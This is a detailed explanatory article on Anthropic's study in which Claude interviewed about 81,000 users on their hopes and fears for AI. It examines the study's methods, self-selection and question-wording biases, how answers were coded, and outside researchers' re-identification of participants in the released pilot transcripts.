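# Anthropic's AI-conducted interviews with 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI

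## What the study is and how AI users were studied before it

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic invited users of its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed about AI by Claude itself. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part, in 70 languages. They typed answers to questions about what they wanted from AI, whether it had given them any of it, and what they feared. Anthropic published the results on 18 March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The largest group, 18.8%, most wanted AI to take over routine tasks so that they could do their jobs better. When Claude asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. The most common worry, raised by 26.7%, was that AI is unreliable. Overall, 67% of the interviewees came across as positive about AI.

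Former staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, which develops large AI models called Claude. The assistant that people use at Claude.ai has the same name. The study's interviewer, Anthropic Interviewer, is a version of Claude instructed to hold a text conversation in which it asks set questions and adds follow-ups that depend on the answers. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, led the project. Besides making Claude and the interviewer, Anthropic recruited Claude's users for the study and used Claude to sort their answers.

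The team that ran the study had already been researching Claude's users for some time. Its page, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, describes both studying how people interact with Claude at scale and interviewing them directly. The interviews are newer, and the team began them to cover what the older methods leave out.

### Polls and usage logs

Opinion polls are the oldest way to learn what people think of a technology. Pollsters put the same questions, with the same possible answers, to a sample of people who together resemble a larger population. Anthropic has also run such a poll. Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a series called the Anthropic Public Record, for which the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. They also flagged which of 20 possible harms concerned them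 and rated how worried they were.

The fixed list makes the counts comparable. People in Iowa and Mississippi chose from the same 17 hopes, and YouGov can put the same list to a new sample next year. Weighting also helps by making the sample match the census. If young men are scarce in the sample, each one who answered counts for a little more. The poll's national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. A poll of the general public also includes people who never use AI.

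The drawback is that respondents can't give an answer the pollster did not think of. One of the 17 hopes was that AI would make life easier in general. Someone who wants AI to handle her email so that she can spend more time with her children may well tick that box, and so may someone who is ill and can't face paperwork. The poll counts their answers as the same and has no follow-up question to distinguish them.

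General polls also include very few users of any one product. Epoch AI, a research organisation, polled US adults with the firm Ipsos in three waves in March and April 2026 and found that 3.0%, 4.4% and 4.3% had used Claude in the past week. A poll of 1,000 adults would therefore include about 30 to 45 such people, far too few to draw conclusions about a smaller group such as teachers who use Claude.

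The company that runs a chatbot has another source: it holds the conversations. Reading them is a different matter, since people tell chatbots private things and send millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described Anthropic's way round this, a system in which AI models do the reading and human analysts see only summaries of groups. It works in stages:

1. For each conversation, a model writes down a few attributes, such as the topic or the task, and leaves out private details.
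2. Software converts each of these short descriptions into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and gathers neighbours into clusters.
3. The system throws away any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a summary, again without private details, and a further check removes clusters where some slipped through.
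5. The system arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones, which analysts can browse.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew in advance. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, so 94% may slightly overstate Clio's accuracy, but it is clearly accurate enough to estimate roughly what share of chats falls under each topic. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

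This sort of tool is behind the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what work people ask Claude to do and in which occupations Claude does the largest share of the tasks. According to PPC Land, the fifth report drew on a million conversations from one week in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported there that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations since November, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. Chatterji and colleagues similarly analyzed 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that 28.8% of messages were for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information, 23.9% for writing, and only 1.9% for relationships or personal reflection.

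Usage logs have a great advantage over any kind of questioning because they record what people did and don't depend on memory or on a wish to look good. But they cover only the chat itself. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that Clio cannot be used to determine what a user intended or what came of a conversation. They found, for instance, that conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care and ageing populations more often than usual. Some of those users may have been looking after a parent and others writing a term paper. Researchers can't always distinguish the two from a cluster title, and they can't learn from it whether the advice helped.

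Logs can also understate how much a conversation mattered to someone. The 1.9% above is a share of messages, so a person who writes code with a chatbot all year and talks to it through one terrible night will barely register under "relationships", though that night may be the first thing they mention when asked what AI has meant to them. Following individuals over time would help, but privacy rules limit this. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), on an earlier Anthropic study of this kind, explained that the researchers looked only at clusters of conversations from many users and never at one user's conversations over time, which makes emotional dependency hard to study.

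Outsiders mostly can't verify studies of usage logs. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let external research groups run their own studies on its usage data and publish whatever they chose, including inconvenient findings, but even these groups never had access to the raw conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues had recommended combining Clio with user surveys and qualitative studies. A year later, Anthropic (2025) gave much the same reason for building the interviewer in the post that launched it. The company could see what happened inside conversations with Claude, but only by asking people could it learn how they used the output afterwards, how they felt about it, and what place they imagined for AI in their future.

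### Interviews, coding and classifiers

A qualitative interview is a conversation in which the researcher has topics to cover but no list of permitted answers. The aim is to learn how people understand their own experience, in their own words. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, stress its flexibility. In quantitative research the investigator holds conditions steady in order to measure how one thing varies with another. A qualitative interviewer may change the questions or add new ones halfway through, because the last answer made a better question possible. (Cotter and colleagues doubt that an AI system can really do this.)

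Unlike a poll, an interview allows follow-up questions. According to Anthropic, many interviewees began by talking about productivity and mentioned evenings with their family only when the interviewer asked what the extra productivity would give them. When people conduct the interviews, a typical study covers only a few dozen participants, because each interview takes a trained person's time and somebody then has to read the transcript closely.

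Researchers turn thousands of free-form answers into percentages by coding them, which means drawing up a set of categories, reading each transcript, and marking which categories apply. Suppose a bookkeeper says she would like AI to do the invoices so that she can be home by five, that AI sometimes makes figures up, and that she fears for the junior staff's jobs. A coder might file her wish under "time freedom" and her worries under "unreliability" and "jobs and economy".

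Anthropic gave each interview exactly one category for what the person most wanted, even if they wanted several things, but as many codes as applied for their concerns. The bookkeeper, for example, got one code for her wish and two for her worries. The nine wish categories therefore add up to 98.9%, with the remaining 1% being respondents who expressed no wish, while the thirteen main concerns add up to about 194%. A wish at 14% was the main wish in 14% of interviews, whereas a worry at 14% came up in 14% of interviews, whether or not it was the person's main worry.

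Anthropic used Claude to read and classify the 80,508 interview transcripts, which would take one person nearly seven working years to read at ten minutes each. Each classifier in the study is Claude with instructions to read a transcript and assign it to a category or give it a score. Older text classifiers had to learn each category from many examples labelled by hand. A large language model can work from a written definition, so a team can add another question to the analysis by writing another set of instructions.

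Scores work the same way. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, used Claude to rate how much more productive each person seemed to have become, from 1 (less productive) to 7. Claude gave a 7 to someone who had made a website in four or five days instead of months, a 5 to someone who had done a four-hour job in half the time, and a 2, which stands for no change, to someone whose code needed several attempts to fix. The order of these scores is hard to dispute, but two human readers could easily disagree about whether halving the time on a task is a 5 or a 6, and an average such as 5.1 is based on thousands of such judgments.

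Human coders make mistakes too, so research teams often have two people code the same transcripts separately and compare the results. But a language model tends to repeat the same mistake across transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues warned that a model summarising conversations can misread slang or miss sarcasm. If Claude mistakes a certain kind of dry joke for praise, it will tend to do so wherever that kind of joke appears, and conducting more interviews won't cancel the error.

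### What self-selection does to a percentage

Self-selection can bias a study before anyone reads a transcript. The participants are the people who chose to take part, and if that choice is related to the opinions being studied, the percentages will be skewed.

The size of the shift can be calculated from the acceptance rates. If a share *p* of all users holds some view, and those users accept the invitation at rate *a* while everyone else accepts at rate *b*, the share among interviewees is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). This equals *p* when *a* and *b* are equal. But if half of all users are positive about AI and they are twice as likely to accept as the rest, 67% of interviewees will be positive, the same figure Anthropic published. These acceptance rates are made up, and the true ones could be closer together or further apart. Still, an unremarkable difference in willingness moves the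 result by 17 points, whereas the random error on a sample of 80,508 is about 0.3 points. A larger sample reduces only the random error.

Participants in the study selected themselves at least twice. First they became Claude users, which few Americans are, and kept using it long enough to see the invitation, which went to holders of personal accounts at least two weeks old. Then they agreed to spend 10 to 15 minutes answering an AI system's questions about AI. People who had tried a chatbot, disliked it and stopped were unlikely to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who had already found enough value in AI to continue. Kirchner's *AI Use*, a news report on the study for the German site heise online, also points out this bias.

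In Anthropic's poll of the American public, 64% of respondents were worried about job losses. The figure was 70% among those who don't use AI at all and 54% among those who use it at work every day. A researcher who could reach only the daily users would have underestimated the public's worry by ten percentage points, even if the questions were sound.

On 19 March 2026, one day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that "67% of people view AI positively" to refer to 67% of interviewees, the only group the figure describes.

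Self-selection has the most effect on overall levels, such as the share of participants who are positive or worried about AI. It usually has less effect on comparisons between groups. If lawyers in the sample complain about AI's errors much more than teachers do, enthusiasm for AI is a poor explanation for the difference, unless it drew lawyers into the study differently from teachers. One person's account of losing a job to AI is evidence that this happens, however that person came to be interviewed.

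### Timeline

- **4 December 2025:** Anthropic launches the interviewer, reports a test on 1,250 professionals, and opens the interview to Claude.ai users for a week. YouGov's poll of the American public is in the field at the same time, from 1 November to 11 December.
- **18 March 2026:** Anthropic publishes the results of the 80,508 interviews, and the next day makes the correction about the 67%.
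- **23 March 2026:** New privacy terms apply to interviews completed after this date. They allow Anthropic to combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of that person's Claude use, which brings interviews and logs together.
- **22 April 2026:** Maxim Massenkoff and Saffron Huang of Anthropic publish the economic analysis of the interviews.
- **May 2026:** Cotter, De and Kumar publish their criticism of AI interviewers.
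- **12 June 2026:** Anthropic publishes the poll of 51,993 Americans. In the same month its Economic Index carries the first results of a survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to the respondents' usage data.
- **2 December 2026:** Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes out, a study of about 2,000 Claude users in which the way people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than the amount they used Claude. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, gives the samples as 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September.

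## The first test of the AI interviewer, on 1,250 professionals

Anthropic tested Claude as an interviewer on 1,250 professionals before using it to interview Claude users. Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdwork platforms, where people take on small online jobs, but all of them had another main occupation. The group included 1,000 people from the general workforce, plus 125 creatives and 125 scientists, whom Anthropic added because AI's role in their professions is contested and changing quickly. Kunal Handa designed the prototype and led the study, which Anthropic published on 4 December 2025.

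### How the interviewer works

Claude wrote the first draft of the interview plan. Anthropic's researchers gave it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. The prompt contained hypotheses about each of the three groups and advice on building a good interview plan, which the company's user research team had helped to write. Claude also received a research goal. For the scientists, this was to understand where AI fits into their daily work, how far they trust it and what stops them from adopting it. Claude then wrote the questions and put them in order, and the researchers edited the result. The finished plan keeps hundreds of interviews on the same subjects and still leaves room for tangents.

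The interviewer first asked scientists to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, according to Li (2026) in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, a paper on the participants' privacy. For the general workers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, derived eight core questions from ten randomly chosen transcripts. The questions cover, among other things, what people use AI for, which tasks they keep for themselves, whether they collaborate with AI throughout a task or delegate all of it, and how their colleagues have influenced their use.

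In the second stage, Claude conducted the interviews, using another system prompt on good interviewing practice. Participants typed their answers in a window on Claude.ai for 10 to 15 minutes. Claude read each answer before writing its next question, so it could follow up on what participants said. Anthropic lists the text-only format among the study's limitations because Claude can't pick up on tone of voice or body language.

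A researcher and Claude went through the transcripts using the interview plan and wrote answers to the research questions, with illustrative quotations. A separate AI tool looked for themes that nobody had specified in advance, grouping similar remarks and counting how many participants had made them. The participants also filled in an ordinary survey about their jobs and habits.

The study therefore has two kinds of percentage. Survey figures are shares of people who all answered the same question, while theme figures also depend on whether the subject came up and whether the tool detected it.

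Putting hypotheses in the interviewer's instructions carries some risk. Anthropic expected creatives and scientists to have distinct concerns about AI, and an interviewer told to expect this may probe harder for those concerns. Human interviewers usually know what the researchers expect to find, too. Anthropic released the transcripts, so anyone can check what Claude asked.

### What the professionals said

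In the survey, 86% of the general workers said that AI saved them time, and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. But many kept quiet about using it, and 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. One fact-checker said nothing when a colleague said they hated AI, and tells no one how they do their own work.

The interview plan probably raised the 69% figure. If Claude asked people how their colleagues had influenced their use of AI, as Wen and Li's list suggests, it prompted stories about disapproving colleagues from people who might never have raised the subject. The figure is good evidence that such stories are common, but weaker evidence of how much the stigma bothers people.

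Of the professionals, 55% expressed anxiety about how AI would affect their future, while 41% felt secure and thought human skills irreplaceable. A quarter of the anxious group set limits on their use of AI, like the educator who always creates lesson plans without it. Another quarter had changed their role by taking on extra responsibilities or more specialised work. Only 8% of all the professionals were anxious and had no clear plan. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was already preparing to change careers. Of all interviewees, 48% had considered moving towards jobs overseeing AI systems.

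Nearly half of the creatives were writers, and a fifth were visual artists. They reported even larger benefits: 97% said AI saved them time, and 68% said it improved their work. A photographer had cut the turnaround on edited pictures from 12 weeks to about three. As with the general workers, most (70%) mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought. Their worries about money were more concrete. A voice actor said that industrial voice acting had essentially died, and a creative director admitted no longer hiring a product photographer who charged $2,000 a day. Claude doesn't make images or music, so many of these complaints concern other companies' products.

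The scientists were the most reserved about what AI could do for them. They used it to review literature, write manuscripts and debug code, but mostly not to form hypotheses or design experiments. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of their interviews. One mathematician said that checking the output took as long as doing the work. Still, 91% wanted more help from AI than they were getting. Few feared for their jobs. One microbiologist had worked with a bacterial strain that required researchers to act when the cells reached particular colours, which people have to see to learn and seldom write down.

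Even if the 125 scientists had been chosen at random, the 79% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the 69% figure for the thousand general workers would have a margin of about three. The samples were not random, and Anthropic warns that people from crowdwork platforms may have more experience of AI, or more positive views of it, than other workers. Most participants were also in Western countries. About 16% of the general sample had computer or mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment according to Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index.

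In the survey reported in that same Economic Index, 86% of respondents again said that AI had made them faster. Neither figure measures how much faster, and people are unreliable judges of that. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked people about their own work, the median answer was that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those numbers.

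Direct measurement has become difficult as well. METR (2026) found that more and more software developers were refusing to join an experiment that required them to do some work without AI. If the developers who refuse are the ones AI helps most, the experiment underestimates the benefit. So the 86% is believable as the share of people who feel that AI saves them time, but it can't be converted into hours saved.

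### What people said and what the logs showed

One result conflicted with data Anthropic already had. The company had earlier divided uses of AI into augmentation, where a person and the AI work on a task together, and automation, where the AI does the task. In the interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation. In Claude's usage logs, the figures were 47% and 49%, with the remainder unclassified.

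The log figures come from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which used Claude to sort conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation: giving Claude a task with hardly any discussion, and giving it a task and then feedback as needed. The other three count as augmentation: asking for an explanation, working through successive versions together, and asking Claude to check one's work. By these rules, asking Claude to translate a document is automation, and so is asking it to edit an email and then make the email more casual.

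Anthropic offered several explanations for the gap:

- The two samples contained different people.
- Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more automated than the work really was.
- People may use different companies' AI for different tasks.
- People may describe their habits inaccurately, or experience their use as more collaborative than it is.

Another, simpler reason is that the two pairs of numbers measure different things. The interview figures are shares of people, grouped by the main way they use AI, while the log figures are shares of conversations. Suppose that 65 out of 100 people collaborate with Claude in 60% of their chats and the other 35 do so in 25% of theirs. If everyone chats equally often, just under 48% of all chats are collaborative, which is almost exactly the figure in the logs. The 60% and 25% are invented, but they show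 that the gap could exist even if every answer was accurate.

Appel and colleagues also used conversations from an unusual month, August 2025. Anthropic (2026) later reported that augmentation had recovered by November and that the August spike had exaggerated the trend towards automation. Augmentation rose slightly again in the February 2026 data that Anthropic (2026) published in March.

| Source | What it counts | Augmentation | Automation |
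|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, published December 2025 | People | 65% | 35% |
| Claude.ai logs, January 2025 | Conversations | 56% | 41% |
| Claude.ai logs, August 2025 | Conversations | 47% | 49% |
| Claude.ai logs, November 2025 | Conversations | 52% | 45% |

The gap in augmentation shrinks from 18 points to 13 against the November logs. The figures also depend on the classifier. When Appel and colleagues used an older Claude model to classify the August conversations, automation came to 45% instead of 49%. The interviewees were talking about their jobs, whereas coursework and personal use together made up 54% of Claude.ai conversations in November.

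Still, some of the gap may well come from how people see themselves or want to be seen. Someone whose colleagues despise AI has a reason to say "I work with it" rather than "it does the work", and 69% of the general workers mentioned stigma. The creatives' interviews contain the same mismatch. All 125 wanted to stay in control of their work, but many recalled moments when AI had made the creative decisions, and one artist put the split at 60% AI and 40% their own ideas.

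Research on other technology also gives reason to doubt people's reports of their own use. In a meta-analysis of 106 comparisons, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) found only a moderate correlation between the digital media use people reported and what their devices had recorded. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 people had donated from their AI chat histories. These people underestimated how often they asked AI for judgments and decisions on personal matters. Such requests are also a kind of delegation, which Anthropic suspected the professionals it interviewed had underreported.

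To settle the question, researchers would need to ask people how they use AI and then check the same people's logs. The June 2026 survey came close by linking about 9,700 respondents to samples of their Claude sessions. Those who handed over more whole tasks also said that AI could do more of their job, so answers and behaviour were correlated. But that question was about what AI *could* do, and a person can answer it correctly while misjudging their own habits. The safest reading of the 65% figure is that about two in three participants thought of AI mainly as something they worked with.

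### How the participants rated the interview

After the interview, Anthropic asked participants how satisfied they were with the conversation, how well it had captured their thoughts, and whether they would recommend the format. On a scale from 1 to 7, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or higher, and 49.6% gave it a 7. About 97% gave at least a 5 for how well the conversation had captured their thoughts. All but 11 of the 1,250 said they would recommend the format.

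Judging by these ratings, few participants found it tedious or irritating to type answers to a chatbot for a quarter of an hour, and few felt misunderstood. That was useful to know before Anthropic offered the same tool to millions of users, because people who feel misunderstood tend to give short answers.

The participants' ratings are much less informative about the quality of the data. Participants could tell whether Claude seemed to understand them, but they couldn't rate questions it failed to ask. The ratings also don't cover the analysis, because participants judged the conversation and not the themes that a second AI tool later assigned to it. If someone sincerely believes that they collaborate with AI but their logs would show otherwise, they can still accurately report that the interview captured their thoughts very well.

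The test also had no comparison group of people who answered the same questions from a human interviewer or on a plain form, so there is no baseline for the 97.6% score. Later experiments by other researchers address that comparison. Anthropic cautions that participants knew an AI system was asking them about AI, which may have changed what they were willing to say. They also came from platforms where people do tasks for pay, which may encourage politeness towards whoever sets the task.

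### The released transcripts and the people in them

Anthropic published all 1,250 transcripts, with some details redacted, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models. Companies seldom release interview material on this scale. The release allowed outsiders to check Anthropic's reading of the interviews against the transcripts, and to check how anonymous the participants were.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first results within a day. Of the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work. Li used widely available AI models that can search the web to trace six of those 24 to specific publications. Some were dissertations, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. The 25% rate cited in accounts of her paper is based on those 24 interviews, and the six traced interviews are about 5% of all 125.

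This matters because Li found scientists who doubted their own technical skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might forbid. Some could not be identified from any one answer, but Claude's adaptive follow-up questions, which make the interviews informative, gradually drew out details that together pointed to one project.

Li wrote to Anthropic on 5 December, the day after the release, asking it to take down the dataset, at least temporarily, and to seek the participants' consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then changed the dataset's description to clarify that the consent covered raw transcripts, and had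 done nothing further by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson repeated the point about consent in Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026), and added that Anthropic follows rigorous procedures in research where people expect anonymity.

Anthropic's defence depends on what the participants understood, and the full consent process is not public. Li points out that the script for the general workers said their answers "won't be personally attributed". Strictly, Anthropic kept that promise, because it didn't attribute answers to anyone. The six interviews Li traced also came from the scientists, not the general workers. But a person can agree to publication without imagining that a stranger could find their name in a few minutes, and few people could have judged that risk in 2025.

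Later attempts found more matches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had correctly identified nine. In October 2026, Wen and Li reported on all 1,250 transcripts and counted 43 matches, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than among general workers or creatives. They notified Anthropic and withheld the names. Nobody outside the company can confirm these matches, so each count may include some misidentified people.

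Removing more names would probably not have solved the problem. Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI models could identify. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Everyone in that set had a public profile online, so the figure doesn't apply to interviewees in general, but it suggests that the combination of details identifies people.

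In her paper, Li also discussed the interviews then under way with Claude users. Anthropic had told those users that it might include anonymised responses in its published findings, and Li urged the company to address the risk before publishing any.

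## How the 80,508 interviews were held and turned into percentages

The professionals in the pilot had consented to the release of their whole transcripts, but Claude's users agreed to less. Anthropic told them before they started that it would use their responses for research and might publish some with personally identifying information removed. In March it published short quotations, most labelled only with a country and an occupation. These contain far fewer searchable details than a 15-minute conversation, so the kind of matching Li did is harder here, though an unusual life story could still identify someone.

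### The invitation and the terms

For a week from 4 December 2025, a pop-up in Claude invited users to take part. Anthropic later wrote that it had invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but the rules it published at the launch limited the interviews to people with Free, Pro or Max accounts who had signed up at least two weeks earlier. Claude for Work, the version that companies buy for their staff, did not offer the interview, so people who used Claude only through an employer's account could not take part.

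One interviewee, an app developer who later posted the whole conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, saw the pop-up invitation on 9 December. The pop-up described the interview as a conversation on "Your vision for the future of AI". People who had no such vision, or didn't want to discuss one, had less reason to click. Anthropic did not state in the main text of its study how many users saw the invitation, so readers can't calculate the acceptance rate from that text.

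The terms for the December interviews allowed Anthropic to use the answers for research and to improve its models and services, and to store them for up to five years. Staff who read the interviews would see them without the user's email address or other account identifier. That step removes the label from a transcript but leaves any revealing details inside it, so people at Anthropic also checked each quotation by hand before publishing it. They removed the names of other companies' AI products too. (The terms for interviews after 23 March 2026 go further and let Anthropic share answers with selected outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, within the choices that participants make during the session.)

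If a user had switched on Claude's memory, the interviewer could also draw on that user's earlier conversations. It may therefore have had information about some people's work or family before their interviews began, but none about others.

Claude began the interviews by asking people not to share anything private, such as health details. Many shared private details anyway, and the published quotations mention misdiagnoses, a learning disorder and grief. The request may still have discouraged others, so the interviews probably understate how often people turn to AI about their health.

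### The set questions and their order

A second interviewee published a transcript as *what the ai*. Claude's greeting is identical in the two transcripts, and the main questions come in the same order and in almost the same words. Both interviewees build software and write in English, so they can't stand for the other 80,506, but their transcripts show which parts of the interview were fixed:

1. **Last use.** Claude asked for the last thing the person had used an AI chatbot for.
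2. **The magic wand.** If they could wave a magic wand and have AI help with anything in their life, what would they choose? Claude followed up by asking what that would make possible for them.
3. **A step towards it.** "We're about halfway through now," Claude told both of them, and asked about a time when working with AI had felt like a step towards that vision.
4. **What would run against it.** Were there ways of developing or deploying AI that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value"? Claude then asked why.
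5. **Return and close.** Claude went back to something the person had mentioned earlier, offered them the chance to stop, and finally asked whether they wanted to add anything.

Claude adapted its follow-up questions to each person. The second interviewee wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling and, when Claude asked about the larger hope behind that, said they wanted to work on independent games far more often. The app developer wanted AI to handle research and planning. When Claude asked what that would free them to do, they compared the role they wanted to conducting a symphony, and Claude's next few questions were about that comparison.

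Claude's magic-wand question to these two people was about "your life", a wording that favours personal wishes. A person who cares most about curing diseases can still say so, but only by going beyond what was asked. The main wish of 9.4% of interviewees was classified as transforming society, and that share would probably have been larger if the question had been about what AI should do for the world.

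The interviews found that 81% of people had seen AI take a step towards their vision, but Claude's wording of the third question probably raised that figure. Anthropic printed the question as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?", which is easy to answer with a no. In both transcripts, Claude instead began "Can you tell me about a time", which assumes that there was one. Someone with no such experience had to reject the premise, which is a little awkward in a friendly conversation. Almost one in five people either did something like that or described AI falling short, so the wording didn't force anyone to say yes. Two transcripts are too few to tell how much the wording raised the figure, or whether Claude used it with everyone.

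Everybody described their hopes before Claude asked what might go wrong. By then they had spent several minutes discussing a wish and a time AI had helped with it, and the question about worries referred back to that wish. Anthropic acknowledges that this order may have led people to focus on the positive and to describe worries that mirror their hopes. It could also have hidden worries unrelated to the wish. An interviewee who dreamed of running a small business and also disliked data centres had to remember that the phrase "what you value" in the question covered data centres too. Anthropic could have measured the effect of the order by asking a random half of the interviewees about their worries first.

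People may also have been getting tired by then. According to *What do you want from AI?*, a newsletter essay that draws on the study's appendix, 97.6% gave a substantive answer to the question about their vision and 88.1% to the one about concerns. Another possible explanation for the drop is that about 11% of interviewees expressed no concern, often because they regarded AI as a neutral tool like electricity, and a short "no, not really" may not have counted as substantive.

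Claude also restated nearly every answer before moving on, usually with a compliment. Human interviewers do this too, to show they are listening and let the other person correct misunderstandings. But a restatement can also attribute to people something they didn't say. The app developer described being "lost in a pretty bad mental space for a few days" after a chatbot had encouraged a spiral of worry. Claude restated this as a frightening experience of "losing your sense of self", a stronger claim that the developer neither accepted nor corrected. When Claude later classifies such a transcript, it has to ignore its own side of the conversation.

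### Which interviews Anthropic counted

The 80,508 interviews in the results come from an original 112,846, according to *Compacting*, a newsletter essay that quotes the appendix. It reports that Anthropic discarded about 32,000 interviews, or 29%, as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Anthropic also filtered out people who did not answer the question about concerns.

Some filter was necessary because transcripts full of jokes or one-word replies contain no vision to classify and would only add noise. But people who are bored by AI, or irritated by a chatbot that asks about their dreams, are also more likely to type a few words and leave. If the discarded interviewees were less positive about AI than the others, removing them raised the share of positive ones. For example, if only half of them were positive, including them would lower the published 67% to 62%. That half is hypothetical,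 and many of the discarded interviews presumably contained no opinion, but the filter could shift the result by more than the random error of 0.3 points.

### From a transcript to codes

According to the appendix, as quoted in *Compacting*, Anthropic's team used a clustering algorithm to group similar answers and derived its categories from the clusters. Claude then assigned each interview to these categories.

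Building the categories from the answers makes them less likely to leave out something people often mentioned. Anthropic still had to decide how finely to divide them, and the ranking depends on that decision. "Professional excellence" comes first among the nine visions at 18.8%. Anthropic kept "life management" (13.5%) separate from "time freedom" (11.1%), though both are largely about relief from chores and obligations. Combined, they would have come first at 24.6%.

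The classifier gave each person's vision only one code, so secondary wishes weren't counted. The app developer's answers could support "life management", because of the planning, or "professional excellence", because the developer wants to concentrate on the work where they add the most. For concerns, the classifier could assign several codes to one person, and the average was 2.3.

To measure sentiment, Claude read each person's whole transcript and rated their attitude to AI from 1 to 7. Anthropic counted a 5 or more as net positive. Claude never asked the interviewees to rate themselves, so the score is Claude's impression of their attitude.

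The set questions also didn't cover people's jobs, so Anthropic inferred occupations from what interviewees mentioned in passing. It warns that these inferences could be wrong. The second interviewee, for example, talked about building software and finishing a project but never mentioned an employer, so they could be a professional engineer, a student or a hobbyist. Anthropic could infer career stage for only about half of the interviewees. Comparisons between occupations therefore include only people whose work came up in the conversation, who may talk about jobs more than others do.

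One published quotation shows how these rules work together. A lawyer in Israel saved time by reviewing contracts with AI, but also asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" The codes in this table are an illustration based on the quotation and Anthropic's published definitions, not the codes that Claude gave the interview.

| What Claude has to decide | Plausible code | What could change it |
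|---|---|---|
| Vision (one only) | Professional excellence | If the lawyer mainly wanted free evenings, time freedom |
| Has AI taken a step towards it? (one only) | Yes: productivity | If the vision was something else, such as writing a novel, saving time on contracts might not count |
| Concerns (as many as apply) | Cognitive atrophy | Other worries would add codes without removing this one |
| Benefit mentioned anywhere | Time-saving, firsthand | Little, since the lawyer describes doing it |
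| Harm mentioned anywhere | Cognitive atrophy, anticipated | If the lawyer had already noticed the loss, firsthand |
| Sentiment, 1 to 7 | 4 or 5 | The balance of the rest of the interview |
| Occupation | Lawyer | Little, if the lawyer mentioned the job |

The lawyer's concern is easy to classify as cognitive atrophy, Anthropic's term for when people who rely on AI lose skills or the habit of thinking. It is harder to tell whether the lawyer has experienced it, because "am I losing" could describe a change already under way or a fear about the future. The answer determines which half of a bar in Anthropic's charts includes the lawyer.

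The sentiment score is the most sensitive to small differences in scoring. A lawyer who is about equally grateful and alarmed could reasonably get a 4 or a 5, but only a 5 counts towards the 67%. Anthropic found that the same person usually felt both hope and alarm, so many transcripts may fall near the line between a 4 and a 5, and slightly generous scoring could noticeably raise the 67%.

### What each percentage is a share of

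Most of the published figures are shares of all interviewees, but some are shares of a smaller group. Anthropic reports that 5% of the "personal transformation" category wanted a romantic connection with AI. The category contains 13.7% of interviewees, so that is about 0.7% of everyone, or some 550 people. Similarly, 79% of those who brought up AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions had witnessed it themselves. Those who had witnessed it make up about 29% of all interviewees.

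The categories for what AI had delivered, six kinds of help plus "AI hasn't delivered", add up to exactly 100%, while those for visions add up to less. Either Anthropic left out people who gave no answer or an unclear one, or the classifier put them in one of the seven categories. Some of them could be in "hasn't delivered", as it includes people who had not yet used AI for what they envisioned.

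### Why unreliability appears as 26.7% and as 37%

Anthropic published two figures for the share of people troubled by AI's mistakes, 26.7% in the chart of concerns and 37% in a later chart that compares AI's benefits for decision-making with its unreliability.

The 26.7% comes from answers to one question, which asked about developments that would be contrary to the person's vision or values. For the 37%, Claude looked for substantive discussion of the problem anywhere in the interview. Someone who had already said that AI hadn't helped because it kept inventing facts might have used the question about concerns to talk about jobs instead. That question was also about how AI *could* be developed, which invites thoughts about the future more than complaints about past errors.

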